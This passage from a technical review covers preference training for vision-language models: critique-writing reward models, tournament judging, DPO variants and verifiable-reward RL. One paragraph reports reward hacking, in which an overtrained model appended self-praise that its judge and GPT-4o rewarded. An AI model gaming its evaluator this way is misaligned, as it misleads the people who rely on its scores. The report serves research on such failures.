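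The reward model was less useful for cleaning training data. Sun and colleagues used it to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's examples and fine-tuned on the rest, but the LLaVA-Bench score rose by less than one point and the other scores hardly changed. They suspect that training has to penalise the fine-tuned model's own bad answers, or that the reward model was too weak.

Later teams have applied RLHF to newer models and to safety. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. But PPO with an ordinary reward model can still lower a model's scores on some benchmarks. In *Generative RLHF-V*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already fine-tuned. One safety score rose from 50.7 to 76.6 and one conversation score from 97.1 to 101.6, while scores on the other five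 benchmarks fell by 0.4 to 3.7 points. They think the weak point is the reward model, which produces a number without any reasoning.

### Reward models that write a critique first

A plain reward model does not use the reasons the MM-RLHF annotators gave for their rankings, so Zhang and colleagues built one with two outputs. The first is a critique of the answer, and the second is a score based on the question, the answer and the critique. In the boat example, the critique might mention that neither man is holding a fishing pole, which would make the answer fairly easy to score.

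The annotators' notes were accurate but terse, so GPT-4o expanded them under strict instructions not to add new claims. The critique output learned to reproduce the expanded notes word by word, as in supervised fine-tuning. The scoring output learned from the usual pairwise loss. During training, it received the expanded notes as input because the model's own critiques would have been poor early on. After training, it uses the model's own critiques instead.

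The team tested several versions on the same 170 pairs as GPT-4o. Strict accuracy is the share of questions for which the model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

| Version | Pairs correct | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 75% | 50% |
| Critiques learned from the annotators' short notes | 79% | 57% |
| Critiques learned from the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
| Human critiques supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

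The 17-point gain from expanded critiques came entirely from long-answer and video questions. Strict accuracy on long answers rose from 40% to 100%, but accuracy fell on multiple-choice, short-answer and safety questions. Each category has only about ten questions, so one or two changed verdicts could account for most of these falls. The scores-only version's overall accuracy of 50% also seems inconsistent with its category figures, which average 55%, so the real gain may be closer to 10 points than 17.

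The last row suggests that finding the errors is harder than turning them into a score. This doesn't hold for safety, where strict accuracy stayed at 17% even with human critiques. Averaging the scores from several model-written critiques didn't help, because an occasional bad critique lowered the average.

A harder test is *VL-RewardBench* (2024), a collection of difficult pairs covering general questions, hallucination and reasoning. The MM-RLHF reward model scored 50%, which is chance level, against 62% for GPT-4o. *R1-Reward* (2025) compares several designs trained on the same 200,000 examples. An ordinary reward model reached 56.4%, one with MM-RLHF's design 60.8%, and one fine-tuned on long written reasoning 64.8%. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts, raised the last of these to 71.9%. These results are good evidence for letting a judge reason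 before it decides.

*BaseReward* (2025) presents a model that returns a score without a critique, which makes it much faster. It improved on the previous best overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench by 14.2%. Critiques are evidently one way to improve a reward model, but a well-built model without them can outperform one that writes them.

Critiques have a practical advantage when image preferences are scarce, because a model can practise writing them on text. *MSRL* (2026) describes a judge trained first on plentiful text-only preferences, then on captions, and finally on a limited set of pairs with images.

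### Comparing answers in groups

In Generative RLHF-V, the judge model takes two answers together, identifies the principles that matter for the question without being given them, reasons about both answers and scores each one. Zhou and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if the answer that people preferred got the higher score and −1 otherwise. Supplying the principles from the annotation guidelines raised accuracy on the training dataset from 79% to 83%, but lowered it by 3 to 5 points on three other datasets.

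Such a judge compares two answers, while reinforcement learning needs one score for each. The team's solution is a round-robin tournament. The vision-language model writes $k$ answers to the same question, and the judge compares each with every other, in both orders:

$$S(y_i) = \frac{1}{2(k-1)} \sum_{j \neq i} \big(s(y_i \mid y_i, y_j) + s(y_i \mid y_j, y_i)\big)$$

Here $s(y_i \mid y_i, y_j)$ is the score of answer $y_i$ when it comes first and $y_j$ second. With five answers, the usual number in the experiments, each final score averages eight results, and the judge runs 20 times per question. Using both orders cancels out a judge's bias toward the first answer. The scores then go to GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer with the others for the same question.

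*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) supports pairwise comparison with evidence from a related task, judging generated images. When a judge saw all the candidates at once, adding images that it rated below both leading candidates often changed its choice. Having the judge compare two images at a time, in both orders, gave a better training reward.

Generative RLHF-V raised scores by an average of 18.1% across four models and seven benchmarks, compared with 5.3% for RLHF with an ordinary reward model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which scored lower on five benchmarks after PPO, improved on all seven with Generative RLHF-V. The benefit grew with the number of answers in the tournament, whereas an ordinary reward model gained little from more answers.

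The judge remained mediocre at grading. On more than 5,000 answers that people had scored from 1 to 5, its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores, compared with 0.37 without the tournament and 0.48 for GPT-4o. The untrained judge reached 0.41, so reinforcement learning barely helped on this task. It helped more when the judge had to choose between two answers from unfamiliar datasets.

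The benchmark gains also need to be interpreted with some care. When the team deliberately overtrained the system, running both stages for five passes through the data instead of two, the vision-language model began to add long passages praising its own answers. The system's judge rewarded this, as did GPT-4o, the outside judge in the evaluation, which tended to repeat the praise. With those passages removed, the answers scored lower than those of a normally trained model. Zhou and colleagues suspect that overtraining had damaged the judge's ability to read text in images, so it accepted the answer without checking it. Evaluation by a similar judge will miss this kind of reward hacking. Nothing suggests that it affected the main results, but several of those also depend on models as graders.

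### How accurate reward models are now

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tested general-purpose models as judges on 5,211 expert-labelled pairs. The best two, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 72% of the time. Most models struggled with reasoning and safety.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to Multimodal RewardBench, with 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks. Three tasks involve generating or editing images. The fourth, reasoning about images, is closest to what vision-language models do, and it includes responses that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

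| Judge | Image reasoning | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 59.7% |

People score above 90%, partly because the team discarded pairs on which its annotators disagreed. The strongest judge tested dates from late 2025, and newer models probably do better. GPT-4o scored close to chance on image reasoning, which matters for older research because many papers have used it to grade their results. Hu and colleagues consider it no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest models.

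Specialised reward models did worse than strong general-purpose models. UnifiedReward, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on human preferences, scored 55.1% on reasoning pairs with text-only answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B without that training scored 53.7%, Qwen3-VL-32B 69.9% and GPT-5 83.8%. One likely reason is that reward models are trained on answers from older systems but used to judge answers from newer ones.

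Strong judges can also be biased toward answers with pictures. Some answers in the benchmark include pictures that a model drew while reasoning. When only one of the two answers had pictures, GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 88.2% of the time if they preferred that answer, but only 38.9% if they preferred the text-only answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, with a smaller gap of 17.9 points.

It is less clear whether a better benchmark score leads to better training. Hu and colleagues had seven judges pick the best of eight answers and found that the judges' benchmark accuracy strongly predicted the quality of their picks. When GPT-5 chose the answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on a visual reasoning test rose from 32% to 45%. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports nearly the opposite. Two small reward models scored about the same on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.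 A third, trained on mistakes that captioning models had actually made, scored lower on every reward benchmark but reduced hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR when used to choose among captions.

The two findings are compatible. Hu and colleagues compared judges of very different ability, while the small reward models were close variants of one design. A benchmark that can separate GPT-5 from a weak open model may not help in choosing between two similar reward models. Picking the best of several answers is also a less demanding test of a judge than reinforcement learning, in which thousands of updates can train the model to exploit the judge's errors.

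### Judging from the text alone

One such weakness is that a reward model may make little use of the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three of the datasets from the previous section (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V). On new pairs from the dataset each model was trained on, average accuracy was 91.4%. It fell by only 2.8 points when the images were removed at test time, and models trained and tested without images scored only 1.2 points below the original average.

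The most extreme result was for POVID, where a reward model given no images picked the right answer in 99.5% of pairs. The errors deliberately introduced with GPT-4V often added details irrelevant to the question, so the reward model could learn to detect these additions without assessing whether they were true.

Answer length explains only a little of this. Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one as often as it was shorter, and the text-only models were still nearly as accurate.

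Such shortcuts fail on other data. Reward models with images averaged 68.1% accuracy on the two datasets they had not been trained on, and the one trained on POVID fell below chance in one case. On these unfamiliar datasets, the models with images were on average 39.5 points more accurate on pairs that a text-only model got right than on pairs it got wrong. Some of that gap must come from pairs that are hard for any model, but its size suggests that both kinds of model relied on much the same clues in the text.

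As a remedy, Li and colleagues train the text-only model alongside the real reward model. Pairs that the text-only model gets wrong, where the text is misleading or uninformative, get more weight in the real model's training. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. The method needs no new annotation, but it can only work if the dataset contains enough pairs where the text alone doesn't reveal the preferred response.

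*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* builds pairs without such clues. For example, a caption about "two brown horses beside a red fence" is the chosen answer, and the same caption with a blue fence is the rejected one. Length, style and author are identical, so the reward model has to use the image to tell them apart. With the same number of pairs, a small reward model on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL scored 3 to 5 points higher when trained on such edits than on RLAIF-V's pairs. Training with human captions as chosen answers and a model's captions as rejected ones gave 36% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. That reward model had apparently learned to recognise human writing, and when choosing among a model's captions, it favoured those with more hallucinations.

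## Direct preference optimisation with images

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for text-only models in 2023, trains the vision-language model directly on preference pairs, much as supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers. It needs only the model in training and the reference model, and it uses answers collected in advance. Most research on reducing hallucination through preferences uses DPO, according to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). DPO does without a reward model, but this does not remove the textual shortcuts that mislead reward models.

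### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same objective as PPO, which is a reward minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference model. For any given reward $r$, the model that does best on this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid v,q) = \frac{1}{Z(v,q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,q)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(v,q,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the reference model with the probability of each answer multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because that would mean scoring every possible answer, but solving the equation for the reward gives

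$$r(v,q,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,q)} + \beta \log Z(v,q)$$

A model's implied reward for an answer therefore depends on how much likelier that answer has become since the reference model. The pairwise loss for reward models uses only the difference between two rewards for the same image and question, so $Z$ cancels out. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, the loss becomes

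$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid v,q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid v,q)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The quantity in the large brackets is the margin.

Suppose the chosen answer describes the boat without the fishing pole, the rejected answer includes it, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2 relative to the reference model, making the answer about seven times as likely. The log-probability of the rejected answer has fallen by 3, making it about a twentieth as likely. The margin is now 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss has dropped to 0.474.

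Each training step pushes up the probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this strength is 0.05 at the start and 0.038 once the margin reaches 0.5, so a pair has less influence as the model learns to separate its two answers.

### When the picture makes no difference

The image $v$ appears in all four probabilities in the loss, but the loss never compares one image with another. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer would also have risen by 2, and that of the rejected answer fallen by 3, if the photograph had been blank. The margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.474. The model might have learned only that fishing poles tend to appear in rejected answers, or that shorter descriptions tend to be chosen.

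In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, once with the images and once without them. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have done slightly better. Ordinary DPO had raised Bunny's score by only 0.17 points on the six-point scale, so there was little gain to lose by removing the images. Still, the result matches the finding that reward models trained on such datasets can identify the chosen answer without seeing the image.

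Their remedy, mDPO, adds a term in which the answer stays the same and the image changes:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid v,q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid v',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid v',q)}\right)$$

Here $v'$ is a damaged copy of the image. If the log-probability of the chosen answer rises by 2 with either image, the new margin is 0 and this term stays at 0.693. If it rises by 2 with the true image but only 0.5 with the damaged one, the term falls to 0.621. The model can lower this term only by making the answer depend on the image.

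That dependence need not be useful. The term also falls if the answer becomes less likely with the damaged image and no more likely with the true one, so a model could learn to recognise damaged images without reading intact ones any better. How the image is damaged therefore matters. Wang and colleagues got the best results from random crops of less than 20% of the original image, which still resemble it but contain too little to support the answer. With these crops, 27.0% of Bunny's descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object, compared with 40.7% when they used an unrelated image and 40.3% when they left out the image term. An unrelated image is presumably so easy to tell from the true one that the model need not look at details.

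### When good answers become less likely

The other weakness of the DPO loss, which is not specific to images, is that the loss can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected one by 6, the margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 6), again 0.5, and the loss is again 0.474. But the good description of the boat is about a third as likely as before training. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which nobody has judged.

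Wang and colleagues often saw the chosen answer become less likely during DPO, as did Yang and colleagues. This can happen when the chosen and rejected answers share most of their words, because lowering the probability of the rejected answer tends to lower that of the chosen one.

To counter this, mDPO adds an anchor on the chosen answer:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid v,q)} - \delta\right)$$

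With $\delta$ at 0, the default, the anchor adds 0.598 to the loss if the chosen answer has risen by 2, and 0.744 if it has fallen by 1. The two cases, which had the same loss under DPO, now have different losses. Wang and colleagues describe the anchor as forcing the chosen answer's reward to be positive, but it only adds a larger loss when the reward falls. In effect, the anchor is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, with a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes more likely.

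The full mDPO loss is the unweighted sum of the DPO loss, the image term and the anchor. The table compares mDPO with ordinary DPO on the same 10,000 pairs. The Object HalBench and AMBER rates are the shares of descriptions that include an invented object, and coverage is the share of objects in the picture that the model mentions.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench rate | AMBER rate | AMBER coverage |
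|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 2.11 | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

These are large gains over DPO, which improved neither model much. Domain experts who compared Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench found the mDPO version as good or better in 89% of cases. Training on more preference pairs also helped mDPO but not DPO.

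About half of Bunny's improvement over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from the twelve questions with a false premise, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Rejecting a false premise requires looking at the picture, so the image term should produce this kind of gain. But twelve questions is a small sample, and Bunny's score on questions about attributes fell slightly. Its coverage, the share of objects in the picture that it mentions, also fell by 8 points. Wang and colleagues call this decrease minor, which seems to understate it, although LLaVA's coverage hardly changed from its starting level.

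The image term improves results more than the anchor does, but the two work best together. On MMHal-Bench, Bunny scored 2.28 with DPO, 2.36 with only the anchor added, 2.50 with only the image term added, and 2.96 with both. One possible explanation for the larger combined gain is that the anchor keeps the model from satisfying the image term by making answers less likely. Further anchors to keep down the likelihood of the rejected answer, or of the answer given the damaged image, brought no clear benefit.

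Yang and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with versions of both terms. When they removed either one, the model more often got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence, which is a more visible fault. This happened in 0.6% of AMBER descriptions with the full version, 6.7% without the anchor, and 15.7% without the image term.

### Giving some words and pairs more weight

DPO scores whole answers, so it does not directly identify which words were wrong. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its word pieces. If a person has deleted "with a fishing pole" from a description, the words before the deletion are the same in both answers and cancel out exactly in the margin. The words after it, such as a later sentence about a television, are also the same, but their probabilities differ slightly because the preceding text differs. In a long answer, many such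 small differences can outweigh the contribution of the deleted phrase itself.

A segment-weighted loss counts some words more heavily:

$$\log \pi^{w}(y\mid v,q) = \sum_{t} w_t \log \pi(y_t\mid v,q,y_{<t})$$

The RLHF-V team used this idea to emphasise the words that annotators had corrected. Yang and colleagues instead weight each sentence by GPT-4V's rating of how severe its hallucinations are. If the sentence about the fishing pole has a weight of 2, a fall of 3 in its log-probability counts as 6. GPT-4V also labels each error as a misreading of the image or a misunderstanding of the language, and they weight the image term by those labels. Both kinds of weight together help, but less than other parts of the method. Dropping them raised the 7-billion-parameter model's Object HalBench rate from 13.0% to 17.0% and its AMBER rate from 11.6% to 12.6%.

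Zhang and colleagues instead weight whole pairs in MM-DPO, the training method that accompanies the MM-RLHF dataset. In some of the dataset's pairs, one answer is only marginally better than the other. The team's critique-writing reward model scores both answers, and the difference between the scores, $\delta$ (not the $\delta$ in mDPO's anchor), sets the value of $\beta$ for that pair:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

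The starting value of $\beta$ is 0.1, and both $w$ and $k$ default to 0.5. A pair whose answers score the same keeps a $\beta$ of 0.1. A score difference of 1 raises it to 0.120, and a difference of 4 raises it to 0.143. $\beta$ cannot exceed 0.15, which keeps an outlying score from destabilising training.

The aim is to learn more from pairs with a clear winner. Methods for text models often measure this clarity by the margin of the model being trained, but that did not work here. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's own signal is too weak on multimodal data, or that human-ranked pairs contain too little noise for such filtering to help. Using a separate reward model instead improved on ordinary DPO with the same data, although the dataset itself had already improved results generally.

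They also add a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO, a common way to stabilise training. This loss directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, much like mDPO's anchor. The best weight for the loss varied, and one of their three models, InternVL-1B, did better without it.

### Answers the model would never write

All of these changes to the loss leave the training answers unchanged. Yang and colleagues argue that the answers are often the main problem, because a model learns little from a chosen answer it would never have written itself. They call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a negligible probability, no matter who wrote it. This is looser than the usual meaning, in which the current model must have just generated the answer.

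Yang and colleagues first argue that the KL penalty prevents a model from ever learning an answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability. Giving such an answer even a little probability would make the divergence between the two models enormous, so the best model under the penalised objective would not do so. This holds only when the reference probability is zero, and language models give every possible text some probability. In practice, the less probable an answer is under the reference model, the harder the penalty makes it to learn.

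Their second argument, about the size of the training steps, is more convincing. Suppose another model wrote the chosen answer, and its log-probability under the reference model is −120. After a few steps, its log-probability under the model being trained is −80. Even if the rejected answer's log-probability has not changed, the margin is now 0.1 × 40 = 4, and further updates on this pair are less than a twentieth as strong as at the start. But if the model's own answers of that length have log-probabilities around −25, it will still practically never write this one.

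Measurements are consistent with this account. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO barely changed the average log-probability the model assigned to 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised.

Their method, OPA-DPO, therefore changes the model before preference training begins:

1. The model answers 4,800 questions about images.
2. GPT-4V compares each answer with the image and a reference answer, and rewrites the faulty sentences with as few changes as possible.
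3. The model goes through supervised fine-tuning on the revised and the reference answers, which makes them likely enough to count as on-policy.
4. The fine-tuned model becomes the new reference model for preference training. Both the revised and the reference answers count as chosen, and the model's original answer is the rejected one.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

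| Training | AMBER rate | Object HalBench rate | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the revised and reference answers | 23.2% | 28.0% | 52.8% |
| Preference training without that fine-tuning | 22.6% | 23.0% | 48.0% |
| Both | 11.6% | 13.0% | 47.9% |

Fine-tuning or preference training alone removes about a third of the hallucinations on AMBER, and the two together remove two thirds. The preference training changes the model surprisingly little. On the 200 revised answers, the average KL divergence per word piece was 0.276 for the fine-tuning and only 0.025 for the preference training that followed.

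The trained model is also more cautious. It mentions fewer real objects, and it answers "yes" less often on the hardest POPE questions, which raised its precision from 89.1% to 95.6% but lowered its accuracy from 84.9% to 82.6%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may omit ambiguous details. They also emphasise that the method needs little data compared with RLAIF-V, which trained on 16,000 samples. This comparison somewhat overstates OPA-DPO's data efficiency, because its questions and reference answers come from the RLAIF-V dataset, whose creators had already found good answers. RLAIF-V also scored higher on MMHal-Bench, at 3.00 against 2.83.

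### The limits of a model's own answers

The simplest way to get on-policy pairs is to rank several of the model's own answers, as in RLAIF-V. This works badly when all of the answers are wrong, because the chosen answer is then wrong too. Zhang and colleagues sampled up to eight answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter model. For long or conversational tasks, at least one was usually reasonable, but on some hard multiple-choice questions the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

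The two answers may also be too similar for the model to learn much from comparing them. Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, point out that answers from the same model often share errors as well as style, so the preference between them is weak. In their method, a stronger model reads the first answer and writes a short hint, such as "look at the colour of the object". The original model then answers again with the hint in its prompt, and this second answer becomes the chosen one. An additional loss term trains the model to answer as if it had the hint, even when the hint is absent.

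Zhao and Li slightly overstate the case when they call their pairs strictly on-policy. The model wrote both answers, but it wrote the better one with the help of a hint, and DPO measures how likely that answer is without the hint. If the hint revealed something the model could not have recognised without it, the answer may be nearly as unlikely as one from another model. Still, using a hint keeps the model's own wording, which a rewrite by GPT-4V may not.

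*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, an Apple study, casts some doubt on whether on-policy pairs are always better. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO in three ways. The offline version used the POVID dataset. In the online version, the model generated new answers during training and a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model ranked them. The mixed version drew on either source with equal probability. The hallucination scores below come from a variant of MMHal-Bench that lets the grader see the image.

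| Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench with image | LLaVA-Bench | Objects recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| Offline | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 73.5% |
| Online | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 68.5% |
| Mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 74.5% |

The offline pairs reduced hallucination more, even though their mistakes came from GPT-4V, while the online pairs improved conversation. The mixture kept most of both benefits. This does not flatly contradict Yang and colleagues. POVID's chosen answers come from LLaVA's own fine-tuning data, so the model probably already found them likely, which makes them on-policy by Yang and colleagues' definition. The manufactured mistakes also target hallucination specifically, whereas two sampled answers may differ in many ways unrelated to the image.

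The Apple researchers also compared three public datasets, cutting each to 5,000 pairs because earlier papers had used different amounts of data and different models. RLHF-V's human corrections gave the best score on the image-aware version of MMHal-Bench, 3.35, even though most of the corrected answers came from other models. However, training on RLHF-V lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 80.9 to 72.1 and the share of objects recalled from 68.1% to 64.7%. VLFeedback and POVID improved the MMHal-Bench score less, to 3.00 and 2.93, but did not make the model less helpful. Using all 80,000 VLFeedback pairs instead of 5,000 raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 83.1 to 90.6, but did not improve the MMHal-Bench score further and lowered the POPE score by more than four points. More data evidently improves the model on whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which in VLFeedback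 is mostly general answer quality.

The same study describes an efficient way to get rejected answers from the model itself, called bias-driven hallucination sampling. The method hides about 99% of the image vectors from the language model. LLaVA-1.6 represents each image with many overlapping vectors, which is probably why so many must be hidden before the model starts to hallucinate. The method keeps the first part of each sentence of a good answer and has the model complete the rest with those vectors hidden, so the mistakes reflect the model's language prior. If the result means nearly the same as the original, the method generates another.

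With 5,000 such pairs, the model recalled 75.6% of objects and scored 86.3 on LLaVA-Bench, better than with the full POVID dataset. Its score on the image-aware MMHal-Bench was 2.71, slightly below the untrained model's. Generating new rejected answers during training raised this to 2.99. This is some evidence that on-policy data helps, since the source of the mistakes stayed the same.

### Two variants from 2026

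Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) address a different complaint in *DA-DPO*, that DPO often makes a model worse at general tasks. They attribute this to pairs that are too easy. When they sorted held-out pairs by difficulty and tracked them during training, the margin grew fastest on the easy pairs and lagged on the hard ones.

Their method estimates difficulty without training another model. It uses CLIP, a network that matches images with texts, to measure how much better the chosen answer fits the picture than the rejected one, and a vision-language model to measure how much more probable the chosen answer is. It converts both differences to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, giving more weight to the model that more often scores the chosen answer higher. It then multiplies $\beta$ by 1 plus this average, so with a starting value of 0.2, the hardest pairs keep a $\beta$ close to 0.2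 and the easiest get one close to 0.4.

MM-DPO and Qiu and colleagues both give clear pairs a higher $\beta$, but for opposite reasons. MM-DPO does it to learn more from them, while Qiu and colleagues do it to learn less, on the ground that a higher $\beta$ holds the model closer to the reference. The formula for the strength of an update accounts for both effects. At the start of training, a pair with a $\beta$ of 0.4 has twice the effect of one with 0.2, but its margin also grows twice as fast for the same change in log-probabilities. By the time the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected one's has fallen by 3, the strength is 0.048 for the easy pair and 0.054 for the hard one. A higher $\beta$ therefore makes early updates on a pair stronger and later ones weaker. In MM-DPO, where $\beta$ rises by at most half, the higher $\beta$ starts to give weaker updates at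 a combined change of about 10 instead of 4.4.

On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a newer model than LLaVA-1.5, DPO lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 41.3% to 34.3%, and DA-DPO lowered it to 28.0%. DPO also reduced accuracy on GQA, a test of reasoning about images, from 59.6% to 55.0%, while DA-DPO kept it at 59.2%. Both methods lowered the LLaVA-Bench score, from 80.0 to 72.9 with DPO and to 73.7 with DA-DPO.

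Qiu and colleagues' evidence that easy pairs are to blame is weaker than their results. They divided the training pairs into quarters by difficulty and ran ordinary DPO on each quarter separately. When they used CLIP to estimate difficulty, harder pairs reduced hallucination more, with an Object HalBench rate of 41.3% for the hardest quarter and 52.7% for the easiest. When they used the vision-language model instead, the rates were almost equal, at 46.7% and 46.3%. Removing easy pairs from the dataset also gave no consistent benefit. In some of the hardest pairs, the rejected answer may be correct, which would limit what a model can learn from them.

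*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) returns to single words. Its method, UE-DPO, gives extra training to words that ought to depend on the image but do not yet. Several earlier methods did nearly the reverse, giving extra weight to words whose probability changes when the image changes, on the theory that these are the visual ones. UE-DPO gives them less emphasis because the model already uses the image to predict them.

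To find uncertain words, the method blurs the image and records the word the model predicts next. It then compares the model's scores, given the clear image, for that guess and for the actual next word of the chosen answer. If the guess scores higher, the actual word counts as uncertain. For example, "television" is uncertain if the model guesses "cooler" from a blurred picture of a boat and still scores "cooler" higher when the picture is clear. Uncertain words get up to 1.3 times the usual weight if they are among the 40% of words in the chosen answer least affected by the blurring. In the rejected answer, the method reduces the penalty on uncertain words that are affected by the image, since they may be correct.

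The method reduced hallucination in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a fairly recent model. After training with it on 5,700 pairs from RLHF-V, 16.7% of the model's Object HalBench descriptions included objects that were not in the image, compared with 30.6% after ordinary DPO and 43.2% before either kind of training. The model's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 90.0% to 85.1% because it answered "yes" less often.

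For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the choice of data mattered more than the UE-DPO loss. On the RLHF-V pairs, UE-DPO lowered the AMBER rate from DPO's 22.9% to 17.4%. The RLAIF-V pairs came from sampled answers, and there were almost three times as many of them as RLHF-V pairs. On these, ordinary DPO already reached 13.4%, and UE-DPO lowered the rate only to 12.5%.

Extra training on words the model cannot ground in the image also risks teaching it only to guess at objects it cannot detect, as with the computer mouse beside the laptop. In one of the paper's examples, the method marks "other people" for extra training because they are tiny figures in the background. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's visual ability may limit what it can learn from such cases. The hallucination rates suggest that the extra training does more good than harm on average, but they don't show whether the model has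 learned to detect these objects or to mention them less.

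## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

All the methods so far need a person or a model to judge which answer is better, and both make mistakes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids this problem by using questions with known answers, such as how many men are in the boat. According to *ASTERISM* (2026), the Tülu 3 project named the approach and applied it to mathematics and instruction following in text-only models, and DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 extended it to long written reasoning. Many recent vision-language models are trained this way after supervised fine-tuning, often with rewards from preference models as well.

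### Scoring answers in groups

In the basic form of the reward, used in *HopChain* (2026), a response earns 1 if its final answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means the same thing for every question, whereas a reward model's scores only rank answers to the same question.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, *DeepSeekMath*. PPO needs a value model to predict how well an answer should do. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and uses the group's average as the expectation. *MIRL* (2026) gives the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers as

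$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} (r_j - \mu)^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\mu$ the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation.

Suppose the model counts the men in the boat four times and answers two, three, three and one, where two is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped update with these advantages, usually with the same penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

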